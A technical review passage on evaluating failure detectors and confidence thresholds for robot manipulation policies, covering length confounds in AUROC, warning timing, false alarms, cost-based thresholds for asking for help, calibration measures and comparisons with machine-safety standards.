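FIPER's tests had already shown that when a detector added up its scores over the whole episode, it recognized failures mainly by their greater length and flagged them late. FIPER therefore uses a window of recent steps. However, longer episodes still contain more windows, and Li and colleagues' whole-episode scores also used windows.

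SAFE's main text bases the AUROC on the highest score in the episode, which would tend to give long episodes higher scores. But according to *EgoOddball* (2026), a November audit of early-warning tests, SAFE's headline figure uses only as many steps as the shortest episode of the same task. That would remove the effect of length within each task. The audit also found four datasets, including recordings from a WidowX and a Franka arm, in which most of the successful episodes also ran to the maximum length, so length does little to predict the outcome there.

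Cutting all demonstrations to the same length can also leave a real sign of failure to detect. *What Demonstration Curation Metrics Do to Your Policy* (2026) tested measures meant to pick out defective demonstrations. The defective ones always ran for 500 steps, while good ones averaged 325, so length alone had an AUROC of 1.000, as did four of the five other measures. Cutting every demonstration to 324 steps lowered the AUROC for length to 0.500 and left the other five measures between 0.440 and 0.761. In 91% of the defective demonstrations, the bowl was already falling at step 324.

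*VLA-Scope* (Zhu, Liu and Liu, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that SAFE's signal reflects more than episode length. They ran OpenVLA on 1,400 episodes of ten LIBERO tasks with altered scenes or instructions. They trained each detector on nine tasks and tested it on the tenth, in rotation. After 60 actions, all 1,400 episodes were still running, so length couldn't help a detector tell failures from successes. At that point, a retrained SAFE had an AUROC of 0.81 in its MLP version and 0.74 in its LSTM version. VLA-Scope's detector, which combines internal features with statistics of the robot's movements, reached 0.85.

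### A clock as a baseline

Elapsed time is a legitimate warning sign, because a robot that is taking much longer than usual is probably in trouble. The table shows the chance of failure based on the number of actions alone, calculated from Zhu and colleagues' counts. The limit was 220 actions.

| Actions so far | Successes still running | Failures still running | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
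| 60 | 751 | 649 | 46% |
| 90 | 598 | 649 | 52% |
| 120 | 226 | 649 | 74% |
| 160 | 25 | 649 | 96% |

An alarm that went off after 160 actions would catch every failure and interrupt only 25 of 751 successes. Its balanced accuracy would be 98%, compared with 75% for FAIL-Detect and the 78% reported for FIPER on other tasks. But it would go off after nearly three quarters of the available time had passed, and the bowl might have been on the floor for most of that time. A detector is useful only if it warns earlier than a timer could, or more accurately at the same moment.

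Li and colleagues propose testing this with a method from medical survival studies. At each planning step, they compare only the episodes still running. These have all lasted equally long, so duration can't explain any difference in their scores. In the scenes with the extra mug, the detector that rewords the instruction had an AUROC of about 0.6 from the first step. Two of the other detectors overtook it by about the twelfth step and reached 0.70 to 0.79. By then, many successful episodes had finished and those left were mostly slow, so these later figures don't describe successful episodes in general.

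The result also depends on which alarms count. After exactly 60 actions, VLA-Scope's detector gave a failure probability of at least 50% in 71% of the episodes that later failed and 12.5% of those that later succeeded. If an alarm at any time from the tenth action to the sixtieth counts, the shares rise to 84% and 51%. An operator who hears every alarm as it happens would experience these higher rates. In this test, 83% of the episodes over the threshold at action 60 failed, compared with 59% of those that crossed it at any time in that range.

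### An AUROC of 0.972 and three warnings per episode

A detector can rank moments by risk of failure very well and still give too many warnings. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, published in June 2026, tested whether OpenVLA's internal activations show that a failure is near. It used five of LIBERO's long tasks, with 100 episodes per condition. Covering part of the camera image with a black rectangle lowered the success rate from 57% to 17%.

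The study trained a logistic regression on the activations to recognize the last steps before a failure. Within failed episodes, it separated the final 15 steps from much earlier ones with an AUROC of 0.972. The area under the precision–recall curve, which is roughly the share of flagged steps that lie in the 15-step window, averaged over all thresholds, was only 0.352. It can be low even when AUROC is high because steps just before a failure are rare.

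The threshold was the score that 5% of steps exceeded in episodes with unaltered images. At this threshold, the detector gave an average of 3.32 separate warnings per episode on those same images. The warnings were short and were active for only 2.6% of the time. Some may have been justified, since 43% of these episodes failed. Still, an operator would get several warnings in a typical episode, whether or not it was going to fail.

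Even these figures may be too favourable, because the study used the same episodes to set the threshold and to count the warnings. The detector's training and test episodes also shared tasks, starting positions and a random seed. When the camera image was shifted instead of partly covered, the AUROC fell to 0.689. The study describes its results as retrospective and calls for tests on independent episodes.

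A detector can reduce brief warnings by waiting for the score to stay high. The detector in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) raises an alarm only after three consecutive frames above the threshold. The threshold is set so that the alarm goes off in 5% of successful episodes, rather than at 5% of steps.

### Warning time, false alarms per hour and new tasks

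A fair test uses fixed time points, or compares only episodes that are still running, and includes a baseline that uses only elapsed time. It also has to measure whether warnings come early enough to help. The usual definition, given for example in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), counts a warning at any time in a failed episode as a detection. An alarm one second before the time limit therefore counts as much as one before the robot drops the bowl.

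FIPER's tests address this with timestep-wise accuracy, which gives a correct alarm less credit the later it comes. A correct alarm 30% of the way through the time limit earns 0.7. But the score depends on how early the alarm comes in the episode, not on whether it comes before the mistake. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) also reports how many alarms come no later than the failure. In one of its tests with π0.5, failures from choosing the wrong object occurred after 6.8 seconds on average, and failures in placing an object after 15.2 seconds. An alarm at 10 seconds would come about three seconds after the average wrong-object failure, but about five seconds before the average placing failure.

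Measuring warning time in this way requires marking when each failure began. *ReAP* (2026) uses an AI model to do this from the recorded images. In its comparison on OpenVLA, SAFE's LSTM version gave earlier warnings on average but caught few failures, while FIPER had a higher balanced accuracy but raised its alarms late. Average warning time covers only the failures that the detector flagged, so it is misleading without the share of failures caught. *FailureSpot* (2026) uses such time marks for training as well, and needs them for only 15% of the data.

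An operator also needs to know how often false alarms will interrupt the work. Suppose a robot attempts 120 tasks an hour and fails in 1% of them. A detector that flags 80% of failures and 5% of successes would raise about six false alarms and one correct alarm an hour. A detector that averaged 3.32 warnings per episode would raise nearly 400 an hour. A false-alarm rate per episode hides this difference if it counts several warnings in one episode as a single alarm. The rate also depends on episode length, so it's hard to apply to a robot that works continuously.

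A measured detection rate is also imprecise when the test includes few failures. If a detector catches 12 of 15 failures, the 95% Wilson interval for its detection rate runs from 55% to 93%. For a robot that fails 1% of the time, a tester would need about 1,500 episodes to see 15 failures.

Finally, the test should include tasks that were not used to train the detector or set its threshold. Park and colleagues retested several earlier methods with OpenVLA on LIBERO's long tasks. Balanced accuracy, for which 50% is chance, fell from 76% on familiar tasks to 64% on new ones for a method that compares features with past examples, and from 66% to 55% for logpZO. An operator who gives the robot a new job should therefore expect both more missed failures and more false alarms than in a test on familiar tasks.

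## When is a robot sure enough to act?

A robot is sure enough to act when the expected loss from failing is lower than the loss from getting help. The required probability of success depends on the task, so no single threshold, such as 90%, is right for everything a robot does.

### The cost threshold

Let $p$ be the success probability, $F$ the cost of a failure and $A$ the cost of asking a person, who can always put things right. Acting alone has an expected cost of $(1-p)F$. It is the cheaper choice if

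$$(1-p)F < A, \qquad\text{or}\qquad p > 1-\frac{A}{F} .$$

Suppose help takes one minute of the owner's time. If dropping a plastic bowl wastes five minutes, the threshold is 1 − 1/5 = 0.8. If the bowl is glass, and clearing up and replacing it is equivalent to losing 100 minutes, the threshold is 0.99. With a success probability of 0.9, the robot should put away the plastic bowl, because the expected loss is half a minute, but ask about the glass one, because the expected loss from acting alone is ten minutes.

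The same threshold appears in Chow's rule (1970), which applies to programs that sort items into classes but may decline to answer. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that such a program only has to determine which side of the threshold the probability is on. If the threshold is 0.8, probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision.

If help can fail and the robot succeeds with probability $q$ after asking, it should act alone when $p > q - A/F$. Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, study a simulated robot that has failed and must identify the cause before it tries again. A wrong diagnosis counts as ten retries, and a question counts as three. The person names the right cause 80% of the time and a wrong one 5% of the time. The other 15% of answers are useless, so the robot falls back on its own diagnosis.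 This makes $q = 0.8 + 0.15p$, and the robot should act alone if $p$ is above 0.59. With perfect help, the threshold would be 0.70. With the imperfect help, the threshold rises to 0.82 if a question counts as one retry, and the robot should never ask if a question counts as ten.

Pathak and Krishna gave six open vision-language models these costs, and none adjusted its behaviour properly. One asked every time, whatever the costs, while another asked in 19% to 29% of cases. These were small models, and current large ones may do better. However, a developer can easily do the calculation outside the model.

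The trade-off can also be measured in seconds. *Practice Is Not Free* (2026) values a success at 50 seconds of robot time, and a person takes 8.8 seconds to reset the scene. If both kinds of time count equally, the robot should ask for a reset when the reset would raise the chance of success by more than 8.8/50, or about 18 percentage points. If one second of the person's time counts as three seconds of the robot's, the increase has to exceed 53 percentage points.

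An operator who can attend to only a fixed share of episodes needs a ranking of episodes by confidence, but not costs or calibrated probabilities. VLAConf's handovers, for example, went to the least confident 10% of episodes.

### Small calibration errors near the threshold

A large calibration error can be harmless. In *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, Hu and Wu (2024) describe a forecaster who predicts a 40% chance of rain when the true rate is 20%, and 60% when it is 80%. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.2, but someone who takes an umbrella when the forecast is above 50% would make the same choices if the forecasts were perfectly calibrated.

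The reverse can happen with the plastic bowl, for which the threshold is 0.8. Suppose a program outputs 0.82 in a fifth of episodes, when the true success rate is 0.70, and is perfectly calibrated in the rest. Its ECE is 0.2 × 0.12 = 0.024, but in that fifth of episodes the robot loses an expected 1.5 minutes by acting, when asking would have taken one minute. Another program that always outputs 0.95 when the true rate is 0.85 has an ECE of 0.10 but causes no loss, because both values are above the threshold.

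The worse a failure would be, the more accurate the estimated probability of success needs to be. If the program estimates 0.995 for a glass bowl and the true rate is 0.97, the robot acts and loses an expected three minutes instead of one. Checking such a high probability also requires a lot of data. By the rule of three, it takes about 300 attempts without a failure to show a success rate of at least 99%.

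*CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) gives a real example of a tiny difference at a threshold. CATWAY decides whether a robot should carry out an instruction, ask about it or refuse. Its costs are as follows.

| | Clear instruction | Ambiguous | Impossible | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry out | 0 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
| Ask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Refuse | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

If an instruction is clear with probability $p$ and otherwise unsafe, the expected penalty is $20(1-p)$ for carrying it out and $p + 2(1-p)$ for asking. The robot should therefore carry it out only if $p$ exceeds 18/19, or about 95%. If the instruction is either clear or ambiguous, the threshold is 5/6.

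In a simple version of the system, a language model classifies each instruction ten times. If all ten answers are "clear", the probability of "clear" is $(10+\nu)/(10+4\nu)$, where $\nu$ is a constant fitted to labelled instructions. The other three classes share the rest equally, so with these costs the robot acts only if the probability of "clear" is above 89.3%. The fitted probability was 88.6% for Gemma 4 and 89.7% for GPT-6 Luna, both without reasoning. Because of this roughly one-point difference, the system with Luna carried out every instruction with a unanimous "clear" vote, while the system with Gemma never carried out a clear instruction.

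The full version of CATWAY also has the model rate ambiguity, infeasibility and risk, and uses logistic regression to combine these ratings with the vote. On a separate set of navigation instructions, this cut Gemma's average penalty from 0.49 to 0.09. Across all six model configurations, CATWAY carried out none of the 142 unsafe test instructions. But it also carried out fewer of the clear household instructions, 72% compared with 92% when the models simply chose an action. The tests covered only written decisions, so they don't show whether a robot could have completed the tasks.

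### Measuring calibration by its effect on decisions

Hu and Wu propose a measure called Calibration Decision Loss (CDL). It is the most that any decision maker could gain from recalibrated forecasts, over all decisions with payoffs between 0 and 1. They show that

$$\text{ECE}^2 \le \text{CDL} \le 2\,\text{ECE} .$$

An ECE of 0.1 therefore means a worst-case loss between 0.01 and 0.2. The loss scales with the payoffs, so if the possible results differ by up to 100 minutes, the worst-case loss is between 1 and 20 minutes per decision.

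Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* that no measure can both limit the loss for everyone who takes the forecasts at face value and be reliably estimated from a finite sample. If every forecast is slightly different, each one occurs only once, and with hindsight there is always a better response to it. They solve this by having users round the forecasts before acting on them. In a simple version, the number of rounding levels is roughly the cube root of the number of episodes. With 500 episodes, that gives about eight levels, far too few to distinguish 0.98 from 0.99. Their own measure, SCDL, can be estimated more accurately from the same data.

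A developer who knows the costs has the easier task of calculating the average cost of the robot's decisions on held-out episodes. These must include episodes in which the robot acted despite low confidence. If it always asks for help when its confidence is below the threshold, nobody finds out whether it would have succeeded, and a program that underestimates its chance of success never gets corrected.

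### Why severity and time stay out of the probability

If the severity of a failure is in $F$, a change in costs moves only the threshold. In CATWAY, raising the cost of an unsafe action from 20 to 100 moves the threshold from 18/19 to 98/99, and the fitted probabilities stay the same. If a developer instead lowered the probability for the glass bowl from 0.9 to 0.5 because breaking it would be serious, the robot would still succeed nine times out of ten, so the probability would no longer match the outcomes. The developer would also need a different probability for every owner, although a cheap glass and an heirloom are equally likely to slip.

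The definition of success should include any time limit on the task, as in LIBERO. Time also limits the robot's choices. If a glass is slipping out of the gripper and a person needs ten seconds to respond, asking for help will almost certainly lead to failure, so $q$ is close to zero. The robot should then try to save the glass even if its chance of success is only 10%.

### CAPEX: how much of a plan to carry out

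*CAPEX* (Aarya, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses calibrated probabilities to decide when a robot should stop and replan. A general-purpose model, GPT-6 Astra, controls a robot arm to produce demonstrations for training other policies. Calling the model before every movement is slow and expensive, so it plans up to 24 waypoints (gripper positions) at once. For each waypoint, the model outputs the probability that the gripper will reach it if all the earlier ones have been reached.

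The stated probabilities averaged 0.94, but the gripper reached only 70% of the 8,458 waypoints it attempted. CAPEX therefore fits a logistic regression to earlier attempts at the same task. Its inputs include the stated probability, the length of the movement and the waypoint's place in the plan. The regression lowered the ECE from 0.24 to 0.05 and raised the AUROC from 0.57 to 0.75.

The robot carries out the plan until it comes to a waypoint with a calibrated probability below 0.5, then takes new images and asks the model for a new plan. It always attempts the first waypoint, however low its probability, so every plan produces at least one new outcome for the calibration. The threshold applies to each waypoint separately. A plan of five waypoints at 0.9 runs to the end, although the chance of reaching all five is only 0.9⁵ = 0.59. (Multiplying is correct here because each probability already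 assumes that the earlier waypoints were reached.)

Aarya and colleagues chose the 0.5 threshold from experience. The cost rule gives the same threshold if missing a waypoint, including the replanning that follows, is twice as bad as replanning immediately.

Across 360 starting positions in 18 RoboCasa tasks, the robot succeeded 53.6% of the time with CAPEX and 12.5% when the model planned one waypoint at a time. The cost per success fell from $9.15 to $1.83. Calibration probably explains only a small part of the improvement, since CAPEX also gave the model longer plans, a tool for locating objects and examples of its own successes. When Aarya and colleagues erased the memory before each episode, which removed both the calibration data and the examples, the robot still succeeded in 162 of 341 episodes, compared with 185 when the memory was kept.

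### Continue, abort or fall

A humanoid robot in the middle of a flip has no time to ask for help, so *Continue, Abort, or Fall* (Ju, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives it three policies to choose from. One completes the flip, one aborts it and tries to land on the robot's feet, and one falls in a way that protects the head and hands. The paper's method, viability-aware policy selection (VAPS), estimates the probability that the robot will avoid a fall during the next 50 control steps (one second). It estimates this separately for continuing and aborting the flip, because from the same position in the air, the robot can sometimes avoid a fall under one policy but not the other.

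The robot continues if the first estimate is above 0.2. Otherwise, it aborts if the second estimate is above 0.87 and takes the protective fall if it isn't. The table gives results for simulated front flips with random disturbances, where a fall means that any part of the robot except its feet touches the ground.

| Available policies | Flip completed | Fall | Head hits the ground |
|---|---|---|---|
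| Flip only | 62.1% | 37.9% | 27.7% |
| Flip and abort | 59.6% | 7.4% | 5.0% |
| Flip and protective fall | 59.6% | 40.4% | 2.0% |
| All three | 59.6% | 26.1% | 1.6% |

VAPS nearly eliminates head impacts but lowers the share of completed flips by 2.5 percentage points. Compared with the version without a protective fall, it leads to 18.7 more falls per 100 flips but 3.4 fewer head impacts, so it is better only if a head impact adds more than about 5.5 times the cost of an ordinary fall. That seems plausible if the head contains expensive cameras.

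Ju and colleagues chose the thresholds so that at most 1% of stable flips would trigger a false alarm, and they didn't measure calibration. If the estimates were calibrated and aborting always worked, a threshold of 0.2 would mean that giving up a flip is 80% as bad as a fall. That is hard to reconcile with the aim of protecting the robot, so the outputs are better understood as scores with tuned thresholds.

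The last policy selected achieved its own aim in 15 of 18 trials on a physical robot (95% Wilson interval 61% to 94%). The first threshold was raised to 0.3 in these trials to trigger more switches.

### Dangerous failures per hour

Industrial safety engineers measure how often a protective system fails. ISO 13849-1, an international standard for machine controls, rates safety functions, such as stopping an arm when someone opens the guard door. Each of its five performance levels corresponds to a range of dangerous failures per hour. In the table, levels a to d come from Certifico, a website on technical regulations, and level e comes from Schneider Electric's *Performance Level (PL)*.

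| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average hours per dangerous failure |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 to 100,000 |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 to 330,000 |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 330,000 to 1 million |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 1 million to 10 million |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10 million to 100 million |

The standard used to call this measure a probability. The current edition calls it the "average frequency of a dangerous failure per hour", with no technical change, according to DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), an overview from Germany's accident insurers.

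In a later report, DGUV explains that the level a safety function needs depends on whether an injury would be irreversible, how often people are in the danger zone, and whether they could still get out of the way. Standards for particular kinds of machine can also set the level directly. The designer specifies the permitted response time separately.

To compare a learned policy with these bands, suppose a robot attempts 60 tasks an hour, fails in 1% of them, and 1% of the failures are dangerous. That makes

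$$60 \times 0.01 \times 0.01 = 0.006$$

dangerous failures an hour, or one a week of continuous work. This is 60 times the upper limit of level a and 6,000 times that of level d. By the rule of three, showing that the policy has fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours would take three million hours without one, or more than 340 years with a single robot.

The 0.006 is a rate of dangerous actions by the policy, while the standard limits the rate, in the same units, at which the safety function that should protect people from those actions fails. Suppose a light curtain stops the arm whenever a hand crosses its beams, and this function meets level d. A dangerous movement can then hit the hand only if the stop has failed. If the owner repairs the stop after the first accident, each failure can lead to at most one accident of this kind. The rate of such accidents is therefore below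 one per million hours, however often the policy errs.

This division of labour exists because engineers can fully specify what triggers a stop function, what it must do and how quickly. They can estimate its failure rate from the lifetimes of its parts, its self-tests and its backup channels. A learned policy's errors mostly come from its training, so it can repeat the same mistake in the same scene even if no part has worn out. Its failure rate can also change in a new kitchen or after retraining, whereas the light curtain does not change. DGUV notes that the standard's software section has no specific requirements for artificial intelligence.

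A safety function covers only the hazards its designers specified. A light curtain can keep the arm away from a hand, but it can't stop the robot from putting a hot pan on a plastic tray. To prevent harms like that, the owner still depends on the policy and on the probability that its next action is right.
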